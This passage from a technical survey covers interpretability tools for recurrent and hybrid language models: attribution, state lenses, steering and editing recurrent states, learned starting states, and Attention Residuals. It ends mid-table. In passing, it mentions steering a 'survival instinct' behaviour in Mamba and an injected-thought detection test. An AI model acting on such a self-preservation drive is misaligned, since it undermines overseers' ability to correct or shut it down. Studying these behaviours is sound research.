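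Holding the gates fixed gives the same result as letting them change if the replacement leaves the gate values unchanged, for example when one name replaces another and both produce the same gate values. Researchers can check this by recording the gates in both runs. The results are most likely to differ for words that make the model discard or overwrite earlier information.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of averaging throughout a model, including its Gated DeltaNet layers. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen tokens masked by an end-of-text token, keeping the response fixed. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the masked tokens.

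Ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at one point, but DeltaTrace uses the slope of the line between the two runs, (h_1 − h_0) / (a_1 − a_0) for an operation that turns a into h. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the values, keys, queries and both gates can all change between the runs. Liang and colleagues calculate the effects of these changes in two orders, each of which gives a valid way to divide the total effect among them, and average the results. The contributions add up to the measured difference, and tokens with negative contributions count against the response.

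In the erasure example, DeltaTrace would assign −0.42 to token 2 if the reference run differed only in having β = 0 there. The sign follows from the layer's equations. The key already returned 2.7 and the new value was 2, so the layer applied a correction of −0.7 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A query of (1, 0) reads 0.6 of that correction, or −0.42.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with an earlier method, FlashTrace, on the attention-only Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows the percentage of the marked evidence that was among each method's highest-ranked tokens. For HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, it shows the percentage of questions for which the method found every supporting fact.

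| Task | Qwen3-8B, FlashTrace | Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace | Qwen3.5-9B, FlashTrace | Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up two keys | 46.3 | 67.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 |
| Look up eight keys | 7.7 | 13.6 | 10.7 | 14.6 |
| Follow variable assignments (average of four tasks) | 76.6 | 87.8 | 75.5 | 89.4 |
| HotpotQA | 75.0 | 85.4 | 58.3 | 95.8 |

DeltaTrace worked about as well on the hybrid as on the transformer. The large gap on HotpotQA comes from only 48 questions, but the method also recovered more evidence on all ten other tasks with marked evidence.

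A method can recover the marked evidence even if the model did not use it, so Liang and colleagues also masked the highest-ranked tokens and measured how quickly the response became less likely. DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks with the transformer and on 9 with the hybrid. With both models, it lost on all three tasks that require several keys, so this weakness probably does not come from the recurrent layers.

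The results do not isolate the benefit of letting the gates change, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Running DeltaTrace with fixed gates on the same hybrid would test this directly. The token scores also combine every route through the model, so they can identify an influential word but not whether attention or a recurrent state carried its information.

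## Reading and editing the recurrent state

Attribution divides an output among earlier tokens but does not describe what a recurrent state contains at a given moment. Researchers can investigate its contents by translating the state into words, or by changing it and observing what the model does next.

Fast kernels do not return the recurrent state after every token, but researchers who want to read or edit it can rebuild it from recorded values, as described earlier. In *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026), states rebuilt this way differed from the model's own by at most about two parts in a million at the layers checked.

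Raw states are hard to interpret even when they are available. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that ten sentences on unrelated topics gave Mamba-130M states whose first eight entries differed only in the fourth decimal place. Measuring similarity between raw states would therefore make very different texts look alike. A lens or a trained probe can still pick out small differences if they are consistent.

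### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here, it gives the change in each entry of the final residual vector when an entry of an earlier residual vector changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, the lens averages these matrices:

J_ℓ = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_ℓ,t

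JacobianLens(x_ℓ) = W_U Norm(J_ℓ x_ℓ)

The average covers a thousand prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can show words that the model might output later, as well as its next word. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

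The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged. A tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but its matrices are trained to match the model's final predictions, while the Jacobian lens's matrices are calculated from the model's derivatives. In the earlier example, a middle layer stored a preference for "Paris" as (0, 2), and later layers turned it into (2, 0). If later layers usually swap the two entries, J_ℓ will be close to a matrix that swaps them, and the Jacobian lens will show "Paris".

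Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, but it can also hide a real effect. If a direction raises the score of "Paris" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the average effect is zero. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens's output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary.

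The formula uses only residual vectors, so it applies to any model with a residual stream. Unlike training a tuned lens, computing the slopes requires gradients through the mixing layers, because a change at one position reaches later positions through those layers.

### Translating the state into the same coordinates

Wang and Reid extended the lens to the recurrent state. They write the state of layer ℓ after token t as one long list of numbers, s_ℓ,t, and calculate

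J^s_ℓ = average of ∂(x_final,t + x_final,t+1 + …) / ∂s_ℓ,t

StateLens(s_ℓ) = W_U Norm(J^s_ℓ s_ℓ)

A state can affect the final vectors in two ways: through the layer's output at the current token and through the states that the layer carries forward. The full-path lens includes both, and the readout-only lens includes just the current output. To calculate the full-path slopes, Wang and Reid work backwards from the last token:

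g_t = r_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1}

Here g_t is the total slope, r_t is the part that goes through the current output, and A_{t+1} describes how the layer carries the state to the next token.

Suppose a text has three tokens and two entries of the state have r_t = 1 throughout. The slow entry keeps 0.9 of its value at each token, and the fast entry keeps 0.1. From the last token to the first, the total slopes are 1, 1.9 and 2.71 for the slow entry and 1, 1.1 and 1.11 for the fast one. The full-path lens would give the slow entry an average weight of 1.87 and the fast one 1.07. The readout-only lens would give both a weight of 1.

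Mamba-3's recurrence also rotates the state from token to token, so Wang and Reid convert each state to the current token's rotated coordinates before averaging. Each entry then has the same meaning at every position.

The residual lens and the state lens both produce vectors in the coordinates of the final residual stream, so the stream remains the common reference even for information that the layer has not yet written to it. The state lens describes a state by the change it would typically cause in the final residual vector, and the model's unembedding turns that change into words.

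Combining the two readings therefore requires no further fitting. The simplest joint reading is r_h + r_s, the sum of the translated residual vector and the translated state. A second version first rescales both to length one, so that the longer one does not dominate. For example, (10, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) add up to (10.6, 0.8) without rescaling and to (1.6, 0.8) with it.

Wang and Reid fitted the lenses on a thousand Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. Because they also excluded some positions, the full-path lens does not capture any effect that arrives more than 110 tokens later, although a slowly decaying state could last much longer.

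### How much the state adds

To test the lenses, Wang and Reid used six groups of tasks with known intermediate concepts, such as "Seattle" in a question about the Space Needle. They measured whether a lens finds each concept by converting the concept's best vocabulary rank over all layers to a score between 0 and 1. A concept that ranks first in any layer scores 1, one whose best rank is 10 scores about 0.5, and one that never enters the top 100 scores 0. The score does not measure whether the model answers correctly.

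The table gives the results for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. The joint columns use the rescaled version. For the last column, Wang and Reid shuffled the entries of the state before translating it, which keeps its size but destroys its meaning.

| Task | Logit lens | Jacobian, residual | Jacobian, state | Joint | Joint, shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
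| Translation between languages | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |

The state lens outperformed every residual lens on all six tasks, and reading the state and the residual stream together did even better on five of them. Combining the two helped most on multi-step questions, where they evidently reveal different concepts.

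The shuffled control is a better baseline for the joint reading than the residual lens alone. On four tasks, adding a shuffled state raised the score above that of the residual lens, so some of the joint reading's advantage there does not depend on what the state contains. This is possibly because the score takes the best rank over 63 layers, which rewards a reading that varies more. Most of the advantage remains when the joint reading is compared with the shuffled control, but on poetry it shrinks to 0.022.

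On order of operations, the state lens leads the best residual lens by 0.129. That residual lens is a tuned lens, which scored 0.666, while the logit lens scored 0.647 and the residual Jacobian lens only 0.460 on the same stream. Comparing the state lens with the residual Jacobian lens alone gives a gap of 0.335, which overstates the state's advantage over the residual stream.

The residual Jacobian lens is well defined for transformer, recurrent and hybrid models, but it did not work equally well in the three tested. On Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, it beat the logit and tuned lenses on all six tasks. On Mamba-2, a recurrent model, it lost to the logit lens on three, and on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a hybrid, it lost or tied on five. In Mamba-2, the slopes depend heavily on context. Matrices of slopes from different texts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 at the first layer, compared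 with 0.54 at layer 56. An average of such different matrices may describe none of them well. Wang and Reid did not measure this similarity in Pythia, so it is unclear whether recurrence is responsible.

The joint reading had a consistent advantage across the pure Mamba models. The plain sum beat the residual Jacobian lens on all six tasks in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, and on five in both versions of Mamba-3. It did so on only four in Nemotron, where the reading was also incomplete because it left out the attention layers' KV cache. The pure models had only 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about recurrent models at the scale of current hybrids.

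Wang and Reid did not build a state lens for Gated DeltaNet, but the backward calculation should still work because the new state depends linearly on the old one when the keys and gates are fixed. The carrying factor A would be the matrix α(I − βkkᵀ), which includes erasure, instead of a simple decay.

### Concepts that stay in the state

One of the prompts was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". Mamba-2 correctly completes it with "Canada". At layer 28, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" was readable at "Needle", fell out of the top 100 at every layer during "its northern border", and ranked first again at the last token.

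This resembles the earlier toy example of a closed gate, in which a value disappeared from the stream and later returned from the state. A researcher who read only the stream at "border" would miss a concept that the model still holds. The same could happen in a transformer, where the information would remain in the cache entries for "Needle".

A question about the month of the emerald birthstone showed the opposite pattern. "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but did not enter the state lens's top 100 at any layer. The model still gave the correct month number, 5. Wang and Reid selected both prompts as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common either pattern is.

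For a broader measure, they gave the models lists of 80 words, such as countries and first names. At each comma, they counted how many of the words listed so far appeared in the lens's top five at any layer. The table gives the average over the last quarter of the list.

| Model | What the lens read | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | State | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | State | 6.7 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | State | 5.9 |
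| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | State | 3.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Residual stream | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Residual stream | 0.7 |

The number of words found depends on how many layers the researcher reads. For Mamba-1, it was 0.3 when Wang and Reid used a small subset of layers and 7.5 when they used all 63. They didn't record which words they found, so these may mostly be recent ones. A different method, which breaks the translated state into a combination of word directions, gave about 18.6 words for both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. Neither method measures how many words the model could recall.

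The comparison with transformers has limits. Wang and Reid list Qwen3.6-27B as a transformer, but it is a hybrid, and they did not read its recurrent state in this experiment. Its figure also comes from their earlier work, which used a different set-up for some of the tests. Pythia is the only transformer in the table, and there the lens read the stream but not the cache, which is the transformer's memory of earlier words. The results show that a state contains readable words from earlier in a text, but not that recurrent models retain more words than transformers.

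### Steering with a difference of states

Paulo and colleagues changed the state as well as the residual stream in their steering experiments. They calculated a state vector the same way as a CAA vector, but from recurrent states instead of residual vectors. Adding it to the state changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV-v5. Steering the state and the stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but the combined effect was always smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination slightly reduced the effect.

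Paulo and colleagues suggest that residual steering and state steering overlap because residual steering already changes the state. A recurrent layer computes its state updates from the residual stream, so a vector added to the stream also affects the state of every later recurrent layer. A researcher could test this explanation by steering the stream while holding the states at their unsteered values.

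State steering needs fewer interventions during generation than residual steering. Paulo and colleagues usually add a residual steering vector at every generated token, but they added a state vector only once, at the last token before the answer. With a vector made from "Use French" minus "Write in English", RWKV told a story about a dog in French. Another vector, made from hate minus love, produced a story about sullen, unwelcoming dogs. These examples don't show how reliable the method is. They also don't show how long the change in the state lasts, because text that has begun in French tends to continue in French anyway.

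### Replacing one concept with another

A lens also provides directions for editing. For each vocabulary item, the direction is (J^s_ℓ)ᵀ w, where w is the item's row in the unembedding, and it has the same number of entries as the state. Wang and Reid used such directions to replace one concept with another, for example "Canada" with "Brazil". Let a and b be the directions of the old and new concept, rescaled to length one, and let d = b − a. They compared three edits, each of which works on a residual vector or a state x:

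- Coordinate exchange swaps the amounts of the two concepts: x ← x − 2d (dᵀx) / (dᵀd).
- Signed transfer moves the amount of the old concept to the new one: x ← x + (aᵀx) d.
- Sign-guarded steering uses the size of that amount but ignores its sign: x ← x + |aᵀx| d.

Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). If x = (3, 1), exchange gives (1, 3), while signed transfer and sign-guarded steering both give (0, 4), so all three edits strengthen the new concept. If x = (−3, 1), exchange gives (1, −3) and signed transfer gives (0, −2), so both weaken the new concept. Sign-guarded steering gives (−6, 4), which still strengthens it.

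In the first test, the model named a member of a category, such as a country. Wang and Reid chose another member from outside the model's top ten predictions and made the edit at every prompt token in the middle half of the layers. An edit succeeded if the new word entered the top five. The table gives the success rate in per cent.

| Model | Stream, exchange | Stream, signed | Stream, guarded | State, exchange | State, signed | State, guarded |
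|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 100 | 93 | 7 | 7 | 65 |
| Mamba-2 | 36 | 13 | 87 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Mamba-3 | 29 | 96 | 98 | 1 | 16 | 91 |
| Nemotron | 19 | 95 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 79 |
| Pythia | 61 | 100 | 75 | – | – | – |

When the stream and the state were edited together, sign-guarded steering succeeded in 333 of 335 cases in Mamba-2 and all 621 in Nemotron, while exchange succeeded in 114 and 130. Wang and Reid emphasise this improvement over exchange, but signed transfer, the older and simpler edit, did better than sign-guarded steering on the streams of Mamba-1 and Pythia. The guard matters most in the state, where exchange and signed transfer almost always failed.

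A likely reason is that edits to the state accumulate. The guarded edit pushes in the same direction at every token, while the other two can push one way at one token and the opposite way at the next. The guarded edit may therefore simply be larger, since Wang and Reid did not match the sizes of the edits. But its direction also matters, because edits of the same size in random directions succeeded in at most 17 of 621 cases when applied to the state, and reversing the guarded edit in Mamba-2 never succeeded. With a much smaller edit of fixed size, the new word rose in rank in 332 of 335 cases but entered the top five in only 49.

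### Why a new concept does not bring a new answer

Making a model output "Brazil" is easier than making it use that concept in its reasoning. In a second test, each question depended on an intermediate concept that the prompt did not name or that the model had to use in a further step. For example, if the edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the correct output is "Isaac". After sign-guarded steering of both the residual stream and the recurrent state, all four recurrent and hybrid models produced "Newton" instead.

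The table shows how many of the 90 questions led to the requested new answer. The last column counts cases where the model output the new concept itself after the joint edit.

| Model | Correct before editing | Stream, guarded | State, guarded | Both, guarded | Said the new concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 55 |
| Mamba-2 | 25 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 37 |
| Mamba-3 | 27 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 74 |
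| Nemotron | 49 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

These models were weak at the task even without an edit, which limited how often any edit could succeed. When applied to both the stream and the state, exchange did better than sign-guarded steering in all four models but succeeded on only 6 to 15 questions. In Nemotron, signed transfer in the stream alone gave the best result, 31 of 90.

Mamba-3 provides the clearest evidence that editing the state can redirect reasoning. Editing only the state produced the new answer to 16 questions, although the model had already given that answer to one of them without an edit. Editing both the state and the residual stream produced the new answer to none. For example, when Wang and Reid changed an elephant into a snake, the state edit produced the new answer, "tongue", while the joint edit produced "snake".

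The stream edit probably raises the score of the new word too directly. The unembedding reads the stream, and the lens directions are constructed to make the model say particular words. A strong edit may therefore put the word in the output before later layers can use it. Wang and Reid have not confirmed a mechanism, and the pattern is not general, since editing the stream worked better than editing the state in Mamba-2 and Nemotron. This is a reason to test the two sites separately before combining them.

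A model may not need a concept to answer correctly, even if the concept is readable in its state. In Mamba-2, Wang and Reid removed up to ten lens directions from the state at every token, in all 33 middle layers. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with only 22 when they did the same to the residual stream. Other copies of the information may have compensated for the loss, so the model may still use the state's readable content. But the high recovery scores for Mamba-2 are not evidence that it does.

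In another test, Wang and Reid inserted an unrelated word into the model and asked it to name the word. Inserting it into the state worked in 93 of 99 trials in Nemotron and 49 of 101 in Mamba-3, while inserting it into the stream worked in 0 and 6 trials, respectively. It almost never worked in Mamba-1 or Mamba-2. The insertion was eight times the average size of the state, and the answer already began with "Yes, I detect an injected thought". The test shows that an inserted concept can reach the output, but it doesn't show that the model would notice the concept without help.

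### Learning a better starting state

A recurrent state normally starts at zero. In *S0 Tuning*, Young replaced the zeros with learned values and left all the model's weights unchanged. The procedure has four steps:

1. Let the model attempt 80 of the HumanEval programming problems and keep about 48 solutions that pass the tests.
2. Give each recurrent layer a starting state S_0, scaled by a constant α.
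3. Adjust S_0 by gradient descent so that the correct solutions become more probable, with a penalty on large values.
4. Load S_0 before the first token of every new prompt and run the model as usual.

For Qwen3.5-4B, S_0 contains 12.6 million numbers across 24 layers. The normal recurrence carries it forward, so it adds no computation after the first token. The table shows the share of the other 84 problems that each model solved.

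| Model | Zero starting state | Learned starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 16.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% | 76.1% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 40.5% | 71.8% |

The gain for the smallest model was not statistically significant. The 9B model started from a low score because Young had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so part of its gain made up for the points lost that way.

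LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, reached 61.5% on Qwen3.5-4B and 71.4% on Falcon-H1-7B, so the learned state was clearly better on one hybrid and equal on the other. The learned state helped much less outside programming. It added 4.8 percentage points on MATH-500 and 2.8 on school mathematics, and it did not improve writing database queries.

Young also tried prefix tuning, which learns extra keys and values for attention, on the transformer Qwen2.5-3B. It lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, which Young takes as a sign that recurrence is important to the gains. But this comparison changes both the model and the method, so prefix tuning on the attention layers of Qwen3.5-4B would be a better control.

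The effect of S_0 depends on the gates. After T tokens, the part of the state that comes from S_0 is S_0 multiplied by the T matrices α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ), where α_t is the decay gate, not the scaling constant. Young measured how much S_0 changed the next-token probabilities as the model read the prompt, and found that its influence had fallen to 0.03% by the last prompt token. Yet for 23 of the 27 problems that the model newly solved in one run, the new solution differed from the old one at the first character.

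Young explains this as a small bias that changes the first token, which then changes the rest of the answer. That would require the two most probable first tokens to have been almost equally probable in most of the 27 cases. If so, the learned state may work partly by choosing a better way to begin the answer rather than by adding knowledge about programming. The learned state did not improve results on database queries, which fits this explanation because nearly all such queries begin the same way.

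The best scaling constant also differed between architectures, at 0.07 for Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5 and 0.65 for Mamba-2 in Falcon-H1. With Qwen's constant, Falcon gained 8.3 points instead of about 31. Someone who tries a state edit on a new model with a constant taken from another may therefore wrongly conclude that the edit does not work.

Young's probes, described earlier, also show that the state contains information about the task before the answer begins. They worked best on the state at recurrent layer 18 and on the residual stream at layer 23.

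### Amplifying the output of the recurrence

Some work on the "state" of recurrent models changes a related quantity rather than the state itself. For example, the bottleneck study by Mohan and colleagues amplifies activations from the recurrent part of a layer but does not change the stored state, the step size Δ or the model's weights.

They chose layer 20 of the 24-layer Mamba-130M because a method for decomposing the model's parameters gave an unusually high entropy there. Within that layer, they kept the activations that varied most across texts and called them "delta-sensitive", although this selection does not measure Δ. They set each of these activations to zero and measured how much next-token accuracy fell. They then multiplied the 435 most important activations by 5 and another 155 by 2, changing 77% of the layer's 768 activations in total.

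The evidence that this removes a bottleneck is weak. Mohan and colleagues call a gain of 17.5% on IFEval, an instruction-following test, the largest for Mamba, but they also give an average gain of 23.32% over all six tests. In their comparison of layers, steering layer 20 left IFEval accuracy at 72.5%, the same as without steering. Their conference abstract mentions five models and the full paper seven, although the average gain is the same in both. They also report 100% accuracy for Mamba-130M on LongBench v2, a test of long documents, but they cut the documents to 256 tokens, so their scores are not comparable with ordinary results on these benchmarks.

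### State sinks and the step size

Transformers often give a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it carries little information, a pattern called an attention sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) found a similar pattern in the table of equivalent attention weights for Falcon-Mamba-7B. The first token received the largest share, and its share grew with depth. However, Endy and colleagues found that cutting the last token's connection to the first had little effect on factual answers in Mamba models, including Falcon-Mamba-7B. So a large weight in the table is not enough to show that a prediction depends on the token.

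*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studied sinks through the step size Δ, which controls how much a layer keeps and writes. It defines a "state sink" as an unusually high Δ at a boundary token, such as the start of a text or a new line. In Mamba-2, all channels in a head share one Δ. About 5% of the heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter model responded specifically to the start of the text.

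They then tested whether these heads matter because of their Δ values. One condition removed the part of Δ that depends on the input, and another silenced the heads' output. The table shows how much each condition raised the model's prediction loss, in nats per token.

| Model | Tokens predicted | Δ changed | Output silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 1.3B | First eight after the start | 0.10 | 1.49 |
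| Mamba-2 1.3B | New lines | −0.08 | 3.74 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | First eight after the start | 0.03 | 1.73 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | New lines | 0.16 | 7.32 |

The step size Δ identified the heads, but they work almost as well when Δ stays at its learned default. A researcher who found the heads through Δ and then saw the damage from removing them might wrongly conclude that the model relies on high step sizes at boundary tokens.

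Nominally the same intervention had a large effect in Mamba-1, raising the loss on the first eight tokens by 1.71 to 3.02 nats. But the operation was different there because the software set the whole of Δ to zero. According to the update equation, a channel with Δ = 0 keeps its old state and writes nothing, so the intervention switches off that channel's memory. The two results are therefore not evidence that Δ matters more in Mamba-1.

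These heads are important for retrieval in Mamba-2. Without them, the 2.7-billion-parameter model failed all 30 trials of finding a fact in a text of about 1,000 tokens, while the intact model succeeded in all 30. Removing the same number of other heads with similarly large Δ inputs had no effect. In Mamba-1, removing the channels that respond to the start of the text reduced retrieval to zero, but so did removing a comparable set of other channels, so the effect is not specific to the start-of-text channels.

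Even in Mamba-2, other heads matter too. Jiang and Zhang selected a second group of 254 heads by how strongly they activated, and only 13 of these were also in the first group. Removing the second group damaged predictions after the start of the text at least as much as removing the first. The shared heads did not explain all of the damage, because at least one of the groups still had an effect without them.

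A simple check recommended for any set of components found with a single probe is to select a second set by another criterion, then separately remove the components unique to each set. If removing those unique to the second set does damage, the probe has missed some of the components involved. In these experiments, the check needed two additional removal runs.

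## Hybrid models without a single running sum

Most of the tools described so far rely on one running sum, in which every layer receives all earlier outputs with a weight of 1. The sum grows with depth, so later layers need larger and larger outputs to have any influence. In March 2026, Kimi, the developer of the Kimi Linear and Kimi K3 hybrids, introduced a replacement for this sum in *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026). The method gives each layer its own weights for the earlier outputs.

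### How a layer mixes earlier outputs

The full version works in four steps, all at a single token position. A layer here is one mixing layer or one MLP block.

1. The model keeps the embedding f_0 and the output f_i of every earlier layer as separate vectors.
2. Layer ℓ has a learned query w_ℓ, which is the same for every token. It scores each stored vector by w_ℓ · RMSNorm(f_i).
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights α_{ℓ,i} that sum to one.
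4. The layer reads the mix x_ℓ = α_{ℓ,0} f_0 + α_{ℓ,1} f_1 + … + α_{ℓ,ℓ−1} f_{ℓ−1}, and the model stores its output as f_ℓ.

If the stored vectors are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), their plain sum is (6, 4). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the next layer reads (2.4, 1). The query is fixed after training, but the weights still vary between tokens because the stored vectors do.

Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory in large models, so the block version groups the layers into blocks. Within a block, the outputs add up as usual. Each layer mixes the embedding, the sums of the finished blocks and the partial sum of its own block. The unembedding reads a final mix of the embedding and all the block sums.

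### The test on Kimi Linear and the released models

Kimi's researchers trained two versions of the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, one with ordinary addition and one with the block version of Attention Residuals. The model has 54 layers in nine blocks, so the final mix has ten sources. The version with Attention Residuals scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other, gaining 1.9 percentage points on average. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the score rose from 36.9% to 44.4%. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The method added less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to inference time.

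Raschka points out that the released Kimi Linear checkpoint, which is not from this experiment, uses ordinary addition. Results on it, such as Afendulev and colleagues' test of its two memories, therefore concern a model with a normal residual stream. For Kimi K3, however, Kimi names Attention Residuals as one of the two main architectural changes, alongside Kimi Delta Attention. According to Raschka, the K3 weights came out on July 27, 2026, and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, on November 4. He describes a change to the successor's attention layers but none to its residual connections.

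Few outside researchers can run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi recommends serving it on at least 64 accelerators. Yandex's AliceAI model, with 80 billion parameters, is more practical to study.

### What later layers receive

With Attention Residuals, one vector per position no longer determines everything the later layers compute. After the fifth block of the Kimi Linear experiment, a researcher would need six vectors at each position, namely the embedding and five block sums.

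*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes such designs as different ways of storing and retrieving information across layers. The table follows that description and includes manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which widen the stream to several parallel vectors.

| Design | What the model carries forward at each token | What happens to a layer's output |
|---|---|---|
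| Ordinary residual stream | One vector | The model adds it to the vector |
| Attention Residuals, full | The embedding and every earlier output | The model appends it to the list |
| Attention Residuals, block | The embedding, finished block sums and a partial sum | The model adds it to the partial sum |
| mHC | Several parallel vectors | The model mixes the vectors and adds a scaled copy of the output to each |

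The full version does for layers what a KV cache does for tokens, while the ordinary stream is closer to a recurrent state.

### Lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a lens, SAE or steering result on a model with Attention Residuals, but the formulas show which parts of each method would need to change.

The logit lens relies on the intermediate vector being a term in the final sum, but the mix x_ℓ that a layer reads is not one. Suppose one block sum is (2, 0), which favours "Paris", and another is (0, 2), which favours "Rome". If layer ℓ gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it reads (0.4, 1.6), and the logit lens decodes "Rome". If the final mix uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the model outputs "Paris" from the same two vectors.

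A lens that follows the original reasoning would start from the final mix and drop the blocks that the model has not yet computed:

BlockLens_n = W_U Norm(α_0 b_0 + α_1 b_1 + … + α_n b_n)

Here b_0 is the embedding, b_1 to b_n are the finished block sums, and the weights come from the query of the final mix. A researcher can calculate this without running the later blocks, because each block's score depends only on that block and a fixed query. Later blocks lower all the existing weights by the same factor, which the final normalisation removes. In the example, this lens would return "Paris". Like the ordinary logit lens, it could still fail if directions change between layers.

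The Jacobian lens needs less adaptation because the slopes it averages exist for every stored vector, even when the final mix is not a plain sum. But the average may be less representative if the weights change a lot between texts.

A probe on x_ℓ can miss information that the model still has. If layer 20 gives a block a weight near zero, that block's content is almost absent from the layer's mix, but layer 30 can recover it by giving the same block a large weight. A closed gate has a similar effect across tokens rather than depth. Showing that the model lacks the information therefore requires probing the stored vectors too, either individually or concatenated.

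An SAE could be trained on any of these vectors, but the choice affects what its features describe. Features of a block sum describe only what that block, or the embedding, contributed. This would have helped in Yap's comparison of recurrent and attention layers, where each SAE covered the whole sum. However, a block in the Kimi Linear experiment still contains three mixing layers, so its sum combines their contributions. A finished block sum also stays the same for the rest of the model, so one SAE could serve all the layers that read it.

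### Steering and patching

Adding a steering vector v to an ordinary residual stream adds it to the input of every later layer. In these hybrids, adding v to x_ℓ directly affects only layer ℓ, because the model computes the next layer's input from the stored vectors, not from x_ℓ. A researcher who reuses a steering script written for an ordinary stream might see a weak effect and wrongly conclude that the model is hard to steer. The closest equivalent is to add v to the input of every later layer and to the final mix, with a smaller multiplier because the mixes are averages.

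Another option is to add v to one stored output. A later layer then receives v multiplied by its weight for that output, so a weight of 0.2 leaves a fifth of v. Because layers normalise their input, v becomes relatively weaker only if that output has a lower weight than the others. If five outputs all have a weight of 0.2, the mix is exactly one fifth of the plain sum, and normalisation makes the two almost identical.

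Steering also changes the weights. Suppose a layer's query is (1, 0) and its five sources all score 0, so each has a weight of 0.2. One of the sources is (0, 2). The table shows what happens when an experimenter adds a vector to that source.

| Added vector | New source | New score | New weight | Push that reaches the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.20 | – |
| (2, 0) | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
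| (−2, 0) | (−2, 2) | −1 | 0.08 | −0.17 |

The positive push is almost five times as strong as the negative one, although both vectors have the same length, so the common check of reversing a steering vector would be hard to interpret. An experimenter could hold the weights at their unsteered values, which would give each push a size of 0.4, but the model would then run in a way it normally never does.

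Edge patching raises the same choice. To replace one layer's contribution to another's input, a researcher has to multiply both the old and the new output by the receiving layer's weight for that source, and decide whether the new output can change that weight. If it can, the weights for all the other sources change too. In the block version, all the layer outputs in a block share one weight.

These complications come from weights that depend on the input. *Attention Residuals* reports a small test of the full version, in which the loss was 1.766 with ordinary addition, 1.749 with fixed learned weights and 1.737 with input-dependent weights. Fixed weights therefore kept more than half of the improvement. A model with fixed weights would be easier to steer predictably, but Kimi chose the version that performed better.

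### Readable weights or a lost target

In July 2026, online commenters disagreed about whether Kimi K3's design helps interpretability. Some argued that it does, because researchers have learned a lot from attention maps, and the new weights show directly which earlier outputs a layer uses. Others saw a serious loss, because the residual stream gave researchers one place where anything important to later layers had to be, and that information is now spread over many vectors.

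Another objection was that the weights between layers are harder to understand than attention between tokens. A researcher who sees that one word attends to another can read both words, but a weight from layer 52 to layer 18 means little until someone knows what layer 18 does. A more hopeful response to the loss of the stream was that architectures were always going to change, and that studying such models may lead to methods that generalise better.

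*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether the weights reflect how much each source affects the model's output. The model was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 with 28 attention layers and no recurrent ones, trained from scratch with block Attention Residuals. It had to find a value in a short list of key-value pairs and choose among four answers, and it was correct 54% of the time. Javadov set the weights of one group of sources to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

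| Source | Weight before attention | Weight before MLPs | Fall when removed before attention | Fall when removed before MLPs |
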